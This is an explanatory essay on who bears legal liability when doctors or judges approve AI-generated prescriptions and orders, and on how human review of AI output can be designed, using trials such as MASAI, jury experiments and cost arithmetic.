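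In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) describe how a clinician who approves an AI's recommendations can absorb legal liability that the people who designed, bought and installed the system would otherwise share. The term is an analogy with a heat sink, which draws unwanted heat out of a machine.

When a court finds a doctor at fault, her employer usually pays the damages, but she can still be a moral crumple zone because she takes the blame. Lawton and colleagues note that clinicians involved in medical accidents can suffer depression or post-traumatic stress. Some doctors already expect to be blamed for AI errors. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* said of a fatal one, "it's still going to be the doctor".

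### A harmful renewal

Suppose a clinic's chatbot interviews a woman who takes apixaban, a blood thinner. She mentions that her stools have been black for a week, a possible sign of internal bleeding. The software records an upset stomach and recommends renewing her prescription. The physician reads the one-line summary and approves the renewal without opening the transcript. Four days later the patient needs emergency surgery for a serious bleed.

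In an American malpractice case, the patient would have to prove that the physician owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably careful doctor, and harmed her as a result. Other doctors would normally testify about the standard. They would probably agree that a careful doctor reads what a patient on a blood thinner has reported, and the software's recommendation would be a poor excuse for not reading it. To prove harm, the patient would need to show that a prompt phone call would probably have prevented the worst of the bleed.

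English law would probably give the same result. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (July 2026) sets out how existing law applies when AI causes unintended harm. Lavy, Munden and colleagues wrote the statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos. It does not bind any court, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements.

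Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) applies the taskforce's statement to clinical negligence. The main test is still the one from the *Bolam* case, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did and that opinion withstands logical analysis. A doctor who does not understand the tool or fails to oversee its output risks being found negligent. The physician who approved the apixaban from a summary would struggle to find responsible colleagues who would support her decision.

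Her working conditions determine whether she is also a moral crumple zone. If she had ten minutes for each patient and skipped the transcript, she deserves most of the blame. If the clinic gave her five minutes for 50 renewals, it created the conditions for the mistake, and a verdict against her alone would hide the clinic's role.

The result changes if the chatbot never asked about bleeding and the patient didn't mention it, because the physician could then have read every word and found nothing wrong. She might still be negligent if a careful doctor would have phoned to ask, but the claim against her fails if responsible doctors renew apixaban on the same information. Clyde & Co calls this the more difficult scenario, because the doctor reasonably relied on bad output that harmed the patient. The law therefore doesn't make the reviewer liable for everything the software gets wrong, and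 the less information the software gives her, the better protected she is.

The clinic could be liable in either version. Under vicarious liability, it normally has to pay for its employees' negligence, but the patient must show that the physician was at fault. The patient could also sue the clinic for its own negligence in choosing the tool, training staff or setting the workload. This claim fits the facts better when the physician had no time, but it takes more evidence.

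English hospital patients have further protection because the hospital owes them a duty of care that it cannot delegate. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce did not address such duties in its draft, but concluded in the final version that a hospital is likely to be liable if AI causes the harm the hospital had a duty to prevent, even if the hospital was not negligent in using the AI. If courts agree, an NHS hospital patient whose chatbot never asked about bleeding could recover damages without proving that any doctor made a mistake.

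The developer is probably the hardest to sue, though it made the original error in both versions. A patient who brings a product liability claim must identify a defect in software whose workings she cannot see, and Lawton and colleagues describe such claims as difficult and expensive. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but it was written for physical goods and probably does not cover software sold by itself. American courts have not settled whether software like this is a product. In many states, a maker of prescription drugs or devices can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, and a developer would presumably try to use that rule.

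A physician or clinic that pays the patient can try to recover some of the money from the developer. English law allows this only if the developer is itself liable for the harm, so the same difficulties apply. Even if the developer is liable, the contract may rule out recovery. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, has complained that AI suppliers sometimes limit or exclude their responsibility, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Liability ‘gap’ in AI health guidance* (2026).

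A patient's lawyer will usually start with the physician and her employer, because that claim needs less evidence and the employer can pay. This is how a reviewer becomes a liability sink even though no rule requires her to bear the whole loss.

### The same renewal without a reviewer

If the software had sent the renewal to the pharmacy by itself, the patient would lose the easiest claim and would have to sue the developer or the clinic that ran the system.

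Her case against the developer would be somewhat stronger. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the taskforce's view that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. The developer could no longer argue that it had relied on a physician to catch the mistake. But the company that sells the chatbot may have built it on another company's general-purpose model. Legal IT Insider reports that makers of such models will not usually be liable for harms they could not foresee.

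| Defendant | A physician approved the renewal | The software issued it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | Liable if a careful doctor would have caught the mistake | Usually no claim, unless she was responsible for the service |
| Clinic | Pays for her negligence, and for its own in training staff or setting workloads | Liable if it chose or ran the system carelessly; an English hospital probably liable even if it did not |
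| Developer | Hard to sue, and can blame the physician | More exposed, but the patient must still prove negligence or a defect |

Under its pilot, Utah promises not to discipline a named prescriber who never looks at the case, but a patient could still sue her. A court would have to decide whether lending her name gave her a duty to the patient. If it did, she would be close to a pure moral crumple zone, because she could be blamed for a decision she had no part in.

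Supporters of mandatory review are right that it helps injured patients by giving them a defendant they can identify and a claim they can afford to bring. But this benefit exists because developers are hard to sue, which legislators could change directly. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, a paper on moral responsibility, adds that the present arrangement gives developers little reason to make their systems safer than profit requires.

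### What mock jurors thought of a doctor who overruled AI

Few malpractice claims over AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors in invented cases. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who found no bleeding on a brain scan that AI had correctly flagged as abnormal. In the invented case, according to the managed care journal AJMC (2026), doctors then gave the patient a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleed and caused permanent injury.

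Each participant read one of two versions, chosen at random, that differed in one detail. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, she read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty of care when she read it once, compared with 53% when she read it twice. If the two groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on that 22-point gap is roughly 11 points, so the effect is probably real but could be much smaller or larger.

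The radiologist was wrong in both versions, and the patient suffered the same injury. The second reading only gave jurors evidence that she had judged the scan for herself. Real jurors would also hear expert witnesses and discuss the case, and most malpractice claims settle before trial.

In an earlier experiment by the same team, more than 1,300 participants judged radiologists who had missed a problem with or without AI. The lead author, Michael Bernstein, said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something AI had correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI. When the AI had also missed the problem, participants were as likely to side with the radiologist as when she had used no AI, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial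 intelligence*.

### The incentive to defer

These results give a doctor a selfish reason to go along with the AI's warnings. Let q be the chance that a warning is right, given everything she has seen. If she overrules it, her expected cost is qL, where L is what a lawsuit over a missed bleed would cost her. If she accepts it, her expected cost is (1 − q)t, where t is what ordering an unnecessary test costs her. She protects herself by accepting the warning whenever:

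q > t/(L + t)

The same formula gives the best threshold for the patient if L and t stand for harms to the patient. Suppose a missed bleed is 100 times as bad for her as an unnecessary test. She is then better off with the test if the warning has more than about a 1% chance of being right. If a lawsuit is 10,000 times as bad for the doctor as ordering a test, the doctor will order it at any chance above 0.01%. When the chance is between those two figures, the patient has a test she would have been better off without.

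Doctors ordered tests to avoid lawsuits long before AI, but now an AI's warning stays in the record, where the patient's lawyer can find it. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He said that when doctors order follow-up tests to protect themselves, patients bear the anxiety and discomfort, and everyone pays for the tests.

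Nothing in these experiments suggests that jurors would punish a doctor for being more cautious than the software, so a physician who stops a renewal that a chatbot recommended runs little legal risk. She has more to fear if she approves a renewal that the chatbot flagged for closer review. Fear of lawsuits should therefore produce more unnecessary calls and appointments than dangerous renewals. But it gives her little reason to look for the mistakes that injure people, which are in the renewals the chatbot recommended.

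English doctors may also face claims for not using AI. The taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who does not use a system that is good at finding tumours. But under the *Bolam* test, a doctor who overrules an AI for a sound clinical reason is not negligent just because the AI is usually more accurate.

The experiments suggest two ways to reduce the pressure. One is to tell jurors how often the AI is wrong, which made participants in the earlier experiment less likely to side with the patient. If nine in ten of a system's warnings are false alarms, overruling one looks much more reasonable. The other is to have the doctor record her own view first. Bernstein told AJMC that reading each scan twice would take longer but reduce liability. It may also help reviewers catch errors, which would give doctors both a legal and a medical reason to do it.

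Hospitals could also change what doctors have to write down. If a doctor must justify only her disagreements with the software, agreeing saves her work. Clyde & Co recommends that clinicians who use chatbots record why they agreed with the output and how they applied it to the patient, which would make agreeing take work too.

### Whom the public blames

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, asked people how they would respond to a hospital after a medical error. In the first study, the 299 participants, most of them British, held the hospital most responsible when AI had acted alone (an average rating of 5.80, where higher means more responsible), less when a doctor and AI had worked together (5.10), and least when a doctor had acted alone (4.67).

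The second study, with 602 people, divided the work between doctor and AI in several ways. The table gives the average ratings.

| Who made the decision | Hospital responsible | Would complain | Would take legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| AI, with limited oversight by a physician | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| AI first, then a physician reviewed its output | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
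| Physician, using AI in her own assessment | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Physician alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

Most review laws require the arrangement in the middle row, but none of its three ratings differed significantly from those for AI alone. People blamed the hospital significantly less and were less inclined to complain only when the physician had made her own assessment with the AI's help. Even then, the difference in legal action could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

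These ratings are about the hospital, so they don't show how much blame the doctor or the developer would receive, the subject of Elish's theory. They are evidence against the idea that a hospital can escape blame by having a doctor check the AI's output. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare’s AI problem isn’t technology, it’s trust* reports the suggestion that hospitals present AI as part of a collaborative process. A hospital that changed only how it presented AI would be taking credit for judgment its doctors had not exercised.

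### Making developers liable

In June 2026 the Medical Protection Society called for Britain to make AI developers liable for defective systems without proof of negligence (strict liability). Its *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) describes a hypothetical patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, who has recently had diarrhoea and vomiting. An AI system wrongly recommends a higher dose, her GP follows the advice, and a week later she is in hospital with a bleed that requires surgery. The society accepts that the GP remains responsible for prescribing but argues that the developer should be liable too.

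The society helps its more than 300,000 members fight claims, so it has an interest in shifting the cost to someone else. But its argument is good when the defect was beyond the doctor's control, because the developer decides what the chatbot asks and can add a missing question for every patient at once.

The European Union has already chosen this approach. Its revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement it, according to Arnold & Porter's *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime*, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Medical Protection summarizes the changes that matter most for AI:

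- A developer can be liable for an unsafe update, or for what a system learns after its sale.
- A court may presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is at least probable.
- A developer cannot use a contract to limit or exclude its liability.

In the apixaban case, a European patient could argue that a chatbot is defective if it renews a blood thinner without asking about bleeding, and she would not have to show how the model works. The directive does not change malpractice law, so she could still sue the reviewing physician as well.

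Great Britain does not have to follow the directive, but Medical Protection expects it to apply automatically in Northern Ireland. A patient in Belfast could then have a claim against a developer that a patient in Liverpool harmed by the same chatbot would not have. The Law Commission's *Product liability* proposes reforms to the British law, including updated defences for cases about digital products.

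Strict liability also has limits. Phillips (2026), in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, argues that negligence law lets a court examine everyone involved, including the hospital staff who bought the tool and should have monitored it. If a clinic has its physician approve 50 renewals in five minutes, the software may be no more defective than in a clinic that uses it properly. Phillips concedes that negligence law is unpredictable here because courts have decided so few cases on medical AI. A patient with a sound claim may also get nothing if the developer is abroad or insolvent.

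### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance would deal with insolvency. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 is a model for it. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. With a similar law for medical AI, the patient wouldn't have to work out whether the doctor, the clinic or the developer made the mistake. Lawton and colleagues discuss a related proposal for clinicians and developers to pool the risk through an insurance scheme.

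Insurance premiums would also reflect how safe the insurer thinks a system is. Suppose one in 100,000 prescription renewals by a chatbot leads to a payout, and the average payout is $300,000. The insurer would need $3 per renewal to cover its losses, most of the $4 Doctronic charges. At one in 10,000, it would need $30, and the service could not survive at its present price. A test on 250 prescriptions cannot distinguish those rates, so a cautious insurer would either charge a lot at first or insist on better evidence.

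Insurance cover for harm from AI is patchy. Browne Jacobson's *AI liability in healthcare* reports that some insurers now expressly include or exclude such harm, but many policies do not mention it. A doctor whose clinic introduces a chatbot may not know whether her insurance covers the prescription renewals she approves.

### Treating the AI as a practitioner

A legislature could instead treat the AI as a member of the clinical staff. The AI could not pay damages, since it has no legal personality and owns nothing, but the law could attribute its conduct to whoever deployed it, much as it holds a hospital liable for a nurse's. That is not the law in England, where the taskforce concluded that an organization cannot be vicariously liable for software, because vicarious liability requires wrongdoing by another legal person.

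Doctronic's malpractice insurance for its system resembles this approach, but insurance does not change who is liable. It pays if a court finds against someone the policy covers. The patient would still have to prove that the company owed her a duty of care and breached it.

A court would then need a standard for the software's conduct. Lawton and colleagues ask whether it should be that of a reasonable clinician or a reasonable AI system. The clinician's standard seems the fair minimum for a company that wants its software to prescribe alone. A developer that objected to it as too demanding would be admitting that its product is worse than the doctor it replaces. The software in the apixaban case would fail the clinician's standard, because a reasonable clinician would have asked about bleeding.

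### Why judges are different

None of this applies to judges, who are immune from lawsuits over their rulings. The American rule is very broad. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), an Indiana judge had approved a mother's petition to sterilize her 15-year-old daughter, without holding a hearing or appointing anyone to represent the girl. Doctors told the girl they were removing her appendix. When she learned the truth as an adult and sued, the US Supreme Court held that the judge was immune, because approving the petition was a judicial act and he had not clearly lacked jurisdiction.

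A judge who signs a model's draft order without opening the file therefore does not risk becoming a liability sink. If the draft omits the photograph of the stained carpet and the tenant wrongly loses $900, the tenant can appeal but cannot claim damages from the judge. American arbitrators have a similar immunity. Immunity is meant to let judges decide without fear of the losing side, and it would be hard to remove for AI-assisted rulings alone without giving every losing litigant a reason to allege that the judge had used AI.

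The tenant would have little chance against the developer either. She has no contract with it, and courts are generally reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses. The new European directive would not help her, because it covers only injury, property damage and data loss. Lawyers are more exposed than judges, since clients can sue them for malpractice and courts can sanction them.

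In medicine, requiring a human reviewer at least gives an injured patient someone to sue. A litigant cannot sue the judge, so in court the argument that review keeps someone responsible depends on appeals, judicial discipline and the judge's duty to give reasons. A litigant can appeal or seek discipline only if she discovers that something went wrong.

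## What review costs and how it can be made to work

A law that makes a doctor or judge review every AI output does not give her the time to do so. If an organization has too few reviewers, either cases wait or each gets less attention. Some ways of arranging review accomplish more in the same number of hours.

### Reviewing 10,000 outputs a day

Suppose a company's chatbot drafts 10,000 prescription renewals a day. If doctors spend three minutes reviewing each one, they need 500 hours in total. At ten seconds each, they need about 28 hours, but nobody can read a patient's answers and check her last kidney test in ten seconds. The table assumes that a reviewer can work on renewals for six hours a day.

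| Time per renewal | Hours of review a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1,667 | 278 |
| 3 minutes | 500 | 83 |
| 43 seconds | 120 | 20 |
| 10 seconds | 28 | 5 |

If the company has 20 doctors and they spend three minutes on each renewal, they finish 2,400 a day and the other 7,600 join a queue. After a five-day week, 38,000 patients are waiting, and clearing that backlog would take about 16 working days even if no new requests came in. If the doctors clear each day's renewals instead, they have 43 seconds for each. A company loses customers more readily over a long wait than over a hurried sign-off, so requiring review without requiring companies to hire enough doctors will tend to lead to hurried sign-offs.

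The price of the service also limits how long a doctor can spend on each review. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, a three-minute review costs $7.50, but Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal. Even if the whole fee went to the doctor, it would pay for only 96 seconds.

Some insurers have set targets close to these. A ProPublica investigation republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, describes dashboards Cigna used in early 2022. The dashboards listed four minutes for a prior authorization and two to five minutes for most drug requests. Debby Day, who reviewed cases there, recalled colleagues telling her they could not do a good job in four minutes.

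ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors refused claims in 1.2 seconds each. Cigna (2023) responds that the process covers common, relatively low-cost tests and speeds up payment to physicians. Three minutes of a doctor's time may well be too much to spend on a cheap test, which is a reason to let software decide such claims openly.

Review can become this quick without any AI. In Utah, police officers submit search warrant applications electronically and a judge approves or rejects them, much as a judge might approve a model's draft order. UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026) describes a study of more than 33,000 applications. The median review lasted three minutes, judges approved one warrant in ten within 60 seconds of opening it, and 98% eventually won approval. KSL NewsRadio (2026) reports that members of the state's judiciary dispute the conclusion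 that judges spend too little time. Their objection is reasonable, because officers may mostly submit sound applications, and nobody can tell from review times alone how many warrants the judges should have refused.

### The price of each error caught

Suppose 1% of the 10,000 renewals contain a serious error, and doctors who spend three minutes on each renewal catch 30% of those errors. They prevent 30 errors in 500 hours, so preventing one takes about 17 hours and costs about $2,500. That is cheap if the error would have put someone in hospital. If a better model makes a serious error in only 0.1% of renewals and the doctors still catch 30%, preventing one takes about 167 hours and costs about $25,000.

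The doctors could instead spend those 500 hours on 2,000 appointments of 15 minutes each. With the better model, the choice is therefore between preventing three serious errors and providing 2,000 more appointments. Which is better depends on how bad the errors are and how ill the patients are. The calculation leaves out any correct renewals that the doctors wrongly stop.

### Whether review is what keeps people waiting

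People who want AI to act alone say that review makes patients and litigants wait. In a 2025 survey of 15 large American cities by AMN Healthcare, a medical staffing company, new patients waited an average of 31 days for an appointment. Most people who already have a doctor can renew a prescription without an appointment, so this wait mainly affects people without a doctor.

The World Health Organization estimated in 2003 that only about half of people with long-term illnesses in rich countries took their treatment as prescribed. People stop for reasons including side effects, cost and forgetting, and faster renewal helps only those who could not get a prescription in time. Pharmacy records could show whether patients who use a chatbot go fewer days without their drugs.

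These figures are a better argument against requiring an appointment than against requiring review. A patient who waits 31 days is waiting for a consultation. If a chatbot asked the questions and the company employed enough doctors for one to approve the draft that evening, the patient would avoid almost all of that wait.

In the courts, too, a judge works on a small claim for only a small part of the time it takes to reach trial. In England and Wales, small claims that went to trial in early 2025 took about 50 weeks on average to get there, according to the Ministry of Justice. Parliament's Justice Committee examined the county courts in 2025 and found that paper files and outdated systems contributed to the delays. A judge who spends ten minutes on a draft order instead of an hour on a hearing can decide six cases in the time one used to take. But most of that time is saved by giving up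 the hearing, which some litigants would want to keep.

Faster rulings would not give people lawyers. In a 2015 study of American state courts by the National Center for State Courts, at least one party had no lawyer in 76% of civil cases. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, found in 2022 that low-income Americans got no legal help or too little for 92% of their serious civil legal problems. Faster rulings would help a landlord with a $900 claim, but they would also help a debt collector that files thousands of claims, often against people who do not know how to answer them.

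### People who ask a chatbot directly

Rules for clinics and law firms do not stop people from asking a chatbot themselves. OpenAI said in January 2026 that, by its own count, more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health, including trivial questions. No professional reviews these answers, though they are advice and the person asking still decides what to do.

A randomized trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, tested whether such advice helps. About 1,300 people in Britain read descriptions of medical problems and had to identify a likely condition and decide where to seek care. On their own, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group free to use any source. Users often left out important details or did not pick the right answer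 from several suggestions. The models dated from 2024, so newer ones may prompt users with better questions.

Reports of serious harm include a 2025 account by doctors of a man who poisoned himself with sodium bromide after asking ChatGPT about alternatives to table salt. The doctors did not have his conversation with the chatbot, and one case is not enough to tell how common such harm is.

Few comparable trials cover legal questions. California's SB 574 puts the duty to verify citations on lawyers, so a tenant without a lawyer can file a chatbot's text unchecked, including citations to invented cases, though courts can still penalize her for it.

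Some people turned away because of a strict review rule will ask a chatbot at home and get unreviewed advice. But the chatbot cannot issue a prescription or enter a judgment, so a rule requiring human review before those steps still applies at the point where advice becomes a decision.

### Selective reading in the MASAI trial

People who have to check everything in too little time may find the work frustrating. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they concentrated on borderline answers or on the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops were small and did not compare how many errors each approach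 caught.

The best-tested version of selective review comes from breast screening in Sweden. The AI produced only risk scores and marks on images, so it was not generative. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, the software scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists knew the score, but they read each scan before seeing any of the software's marks.

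In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues reported on the first 80,000 women. The table shows what radiologists found in the AI group. Its last column uses the paper's assumption that a radiologist reads about 50 scans an hour. It includes both readings of the scans that scored 10.

| Risk score | Scans | Cancers found | Reading time per cancer |
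|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 100 hours |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | About 4 hours |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | About 33 minutes |

The highest-scoring 7% of scans contained 85% of the cancers that radiologists found, so a second reader was far more useful there than elsewhere. The AI group needed 44.3% fewer readings than the other group and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1. Both groups had a false-positive rate of 1.5%. The researchers did not measure how much time this saved.

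Fewer readings would do harm if they led radiologists to miss more cancers. The main test was therefore the number of interval cancers, which appear after a clear scan and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) gives the final results: 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, just inside the 20% increase that the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate. The 12% reduction reported in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) could easily be due to chance. The trial does show that selective reading was not much worse on this measure. It also caught a larger share of all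 cancers (80.5% against 73.8%).

In the Spanish centre's commentary, the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez points out that the trial tested one AI system on one type of machine in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists. Sánchez adds that it did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm). In a statement quoted by AJMC, lead author Jessie Gommers said the time saved might shorten patients' waits, but the trial did not test this. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports similar results from Denmark's national programme, where readers had 33.5% less work and more cancers were found.

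In the MASAI trial, the software both chose the number of readers and marked suspicious areas, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed to the results. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial supports moving reviewers' attention to risky cases but did not test leaving safe-looking ones unread.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) estimated what would happen if radiologists did not read the scans that AI tagged as normal. The German study covered 461,818 women, and the software tagged more than half of the scans as normal. If nobody had read those scans, the AI group's cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the control group's. But radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans tagged normal in the AI group, and those women would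 have been wrongly told they were clear. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not fully correct for. The company that makes the software also took part in the study.

For at least one narrow task, software has worked without a specialist checking its result. Sánchez describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which software looked for eye disease. The software found 87.2% of cases, so it missed about one in eight. Doctors usually recommend regular eye checks for people with diabetes, so a later check can catch some of the missed cases.

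### Deciding before the AI shows its answer

The German study also tested using AI after the professional has formed her own view. If a radiologist judged a scan normal and the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert showed her where to look and prompted her to reconsider. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, though a second radiologist might have caught some of those cancers anyway. They rejected just over half of the alerts, so they were not simply following the software.

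Another prospective study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the human and AI readings more separate. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. If the AI's score was high enough, the scan went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This method found more cancers than two radiologists alone.

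This design's main weakness is that it saves no time, because the professional does all her usual work first. The evidence also comes from images, and Sánchez offers the same sequence for diagnostic reasoning only as an untested concept. For prescription renewals, the clinic's software could hide the chatbot's recommendation until the doctor had read the patient's answers and entered a provisional decision. A hurried doctor could still enter "renew" every time, but the clinic could then see that she was doing so.

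### Routing generated text

*Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) applies selective review to a language model that writes medication instructions for patients. The system compares each draft with the patient's medication data. A person must review the draft before release if it contradicts the recorded dose or timing, leaves out a safety warning, or is too hard for that patient to read. The system records what triggered the review, and supervisors watch for types of error that reviewers keep correcting. The paper describes a design and has no results from users.

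Such checks work best when there is something reliable to compare the text with. A wrong dose will contradict the patient's record, but if the chatbot never asked about bleeding, the record may contain nothing that reveals the omission. Using the model's own stated confidence to decide which outputs need human review is even less reliable.

Some simple arithmetic shows how good the routing has to be. Let s be the share of serious errors that it sends to a reviewer, c₁ the share of those that she catches with plenty of time, and c₀ the share that reviewers would catch if they hurried through everything. Selective review prevents more errors when:

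s × c₁ > c₀

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 renewals contain serious errors, and doctors who spend three minutes on each renewal catch 30 of them. If the company instead sends only the 1,000 riskiest renewals to doctors, who spend 12 minutes on each and catch 60% of the errors they see, review takes 200 hours instead of 500. If those 1,000 renewals include 85 of the errors, a share like the one in MASAI, the doctors catch 51. If the routing is no better than chance, they see ten errors and catch six. The routing has to send doctors more than half of the serious errors for them to catch more than they would by reviewing every renewal. The catch rates are invented, and a company would have to measure its own.

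MASAI's software was trained on more than 10,000 confirmed cancers. A company that renews prescriptions has no comparable collection of proven mistakes, so at first it would have to rely on rules written by doctors, such as having a doctor review every request for a blood thinner.

### Random audits and planted errors

A random audit can find errors that routing misses, because it does not depend on the software recognizing them. Auditing 2% of the 10,000 daily renewals, at ten minutes each, takes about 33 staff hours a day. If 1% of renewals contain a serious error and auditors spot every one in their sample, they would expect to find about ten in a five-day week. If an update doubled the error rate, they would expect about 20, which would be unlikely to occur by chance at the old rate.

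By then the software would have issued about 500 extra bad renewals, and the audit would have examined only about ten of them, so audits mainly protect later patients. Auditors also need better information than the software had, so they should see the full record and sometimes call the patient.

Planting errors in the drafts shows how many the reviewer catches, which an audit of the software does not measure. Airports have for years projected images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice them. A clinic could put one false renewal among every 100 drafts. A doctor who reviewed 200 a week would see about 100 planted errors in a year, enough to estimate the share she catches to within about ten percentage points. She would also have a reason to keep looking when real errors are rare.

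The clinic must make sure that no planted renewal reaches a pharmacy. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, so a good score can create false confidence. Some of the planted errors should copy mistakes the software has made.

### Reviewing only refusals

Insurers already use the design behind many of the state laws on denials. EviCore, which handles prior authorizations for insurers, has an algorithm that can approve a request by itself but, in ProPublica's words, "cannot say no". It sends requests with possible problems to nurses and doctors and quickly approves the rest.

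Whoever sets EviCore's algorithm decides how many requests get close review. ProPublica calls this setting "the dial" and describes it as EviCore's main way of cutting insurers' costs. In Arkansas the company refused almost 20% of requests in full or in part from 2021, compared with about 7% for federal Medicare Advantage plans in 2022. The Arkansas rate shows that refusals can be common even when humans review them. The gap between the two rates does not prove that the algorithm caused wrongful refusals, because the patients and treatments may differ.

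### Recorded reasons and override rates

If a reviewer has to record why she agreed, agreeing takes some work. Software can also record how long she had the file open and how often she overruled the AI. The Utah warrant study was possible because the state's system logged when each judge opened an application and when she decided.

These records are easy to misread, since a low override rate may only mean that the software is good. A target for overrides would push people to change correct drafts. Reviewers may also paste the same reason into every file, or ask a chatbot to write it. A manager can learn much more from override rates by also checking how many planted errors each reviewer catches. A doctor who rarely overrules the software but catches most of the planted errors is probably reading the cases.

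Managers can also use the same records to speed reviewers up, as Cigna's dashboards show. A clinic that wants careful review could instead set a minimum time for risky cases and investigate reviewers who work much faster than their colleagues.

### An appeal to a person

Appeals concentrate human review on the decisions that people dispute. If 5% of 10,000 people appeal and a reviewer spends 30 minutes on each appeal, the work takes 250 hours. Spending three minutes on every case would take 500 hours.

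The saving depends on who appeals. Only about 0.2% of the patients in the UnitedHealth complaint did, and people who are ill or unsure of their rights may be the least likely to. An appeal works better if it is free and takes one click, and if the court or insurer explains in plain words which facts it based the decision on. It should also normally suspend the decision until a person has looked at it.

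### Which designs suit the two cases

The prescription renewal and the deposit order differ in ways that affect which designs will work.

| Feature | Renewal of a blood-pressure drug | Order to return $900 of a deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone undo an error? | A doctor can stop the drug but may not be able to undo an injury | A court can usually order the money returned |
| What is at stake? | Usually little, occasionally someone's life | A fixed sum |
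| How many cases? | Possibly thousands a day for one company | Perhaps dozens a day in one court |
| Does an error come to light? | Often only after it causes harm | The losing party knows the result, though not always the mistake |

Routing suits prescription renewals because there are many of them and severe errors are rare. A doctor could review a renewal before it goes out if the drug is dangerous, if the patient may be pregnant, or if the patient's answers conflict with their records. Auditors could check a random sample of the rest against the full medical record. Planted errors would show whether the doctors were catching mistakes in the cases they reviewed. Appeals and reviews of refusals would do little, because the dangerous decisions are approvals of renewals that patients asked for.

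Deposit orders are few enough that a judge could look at the lease and the photographs and write down a provisional amount before opening the model's draft. At ten minutes each, 40 orders would take her six hours and 40 minutes, a full day instead of an afternoon. If the court does not have the time, a free appeal to a judge is a better fallback here than in medicine, because the tenant knows what she submitted. If the order has to list the evidence used, she can see that her photograph of the stained carpet is missing.

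Even within one court, the right design depends on the case. If the landlord asked for an eviction instead of $900, the tenant could lose her home before an appeal was heard, so a judge would need to examine the evidence before the order took effect.
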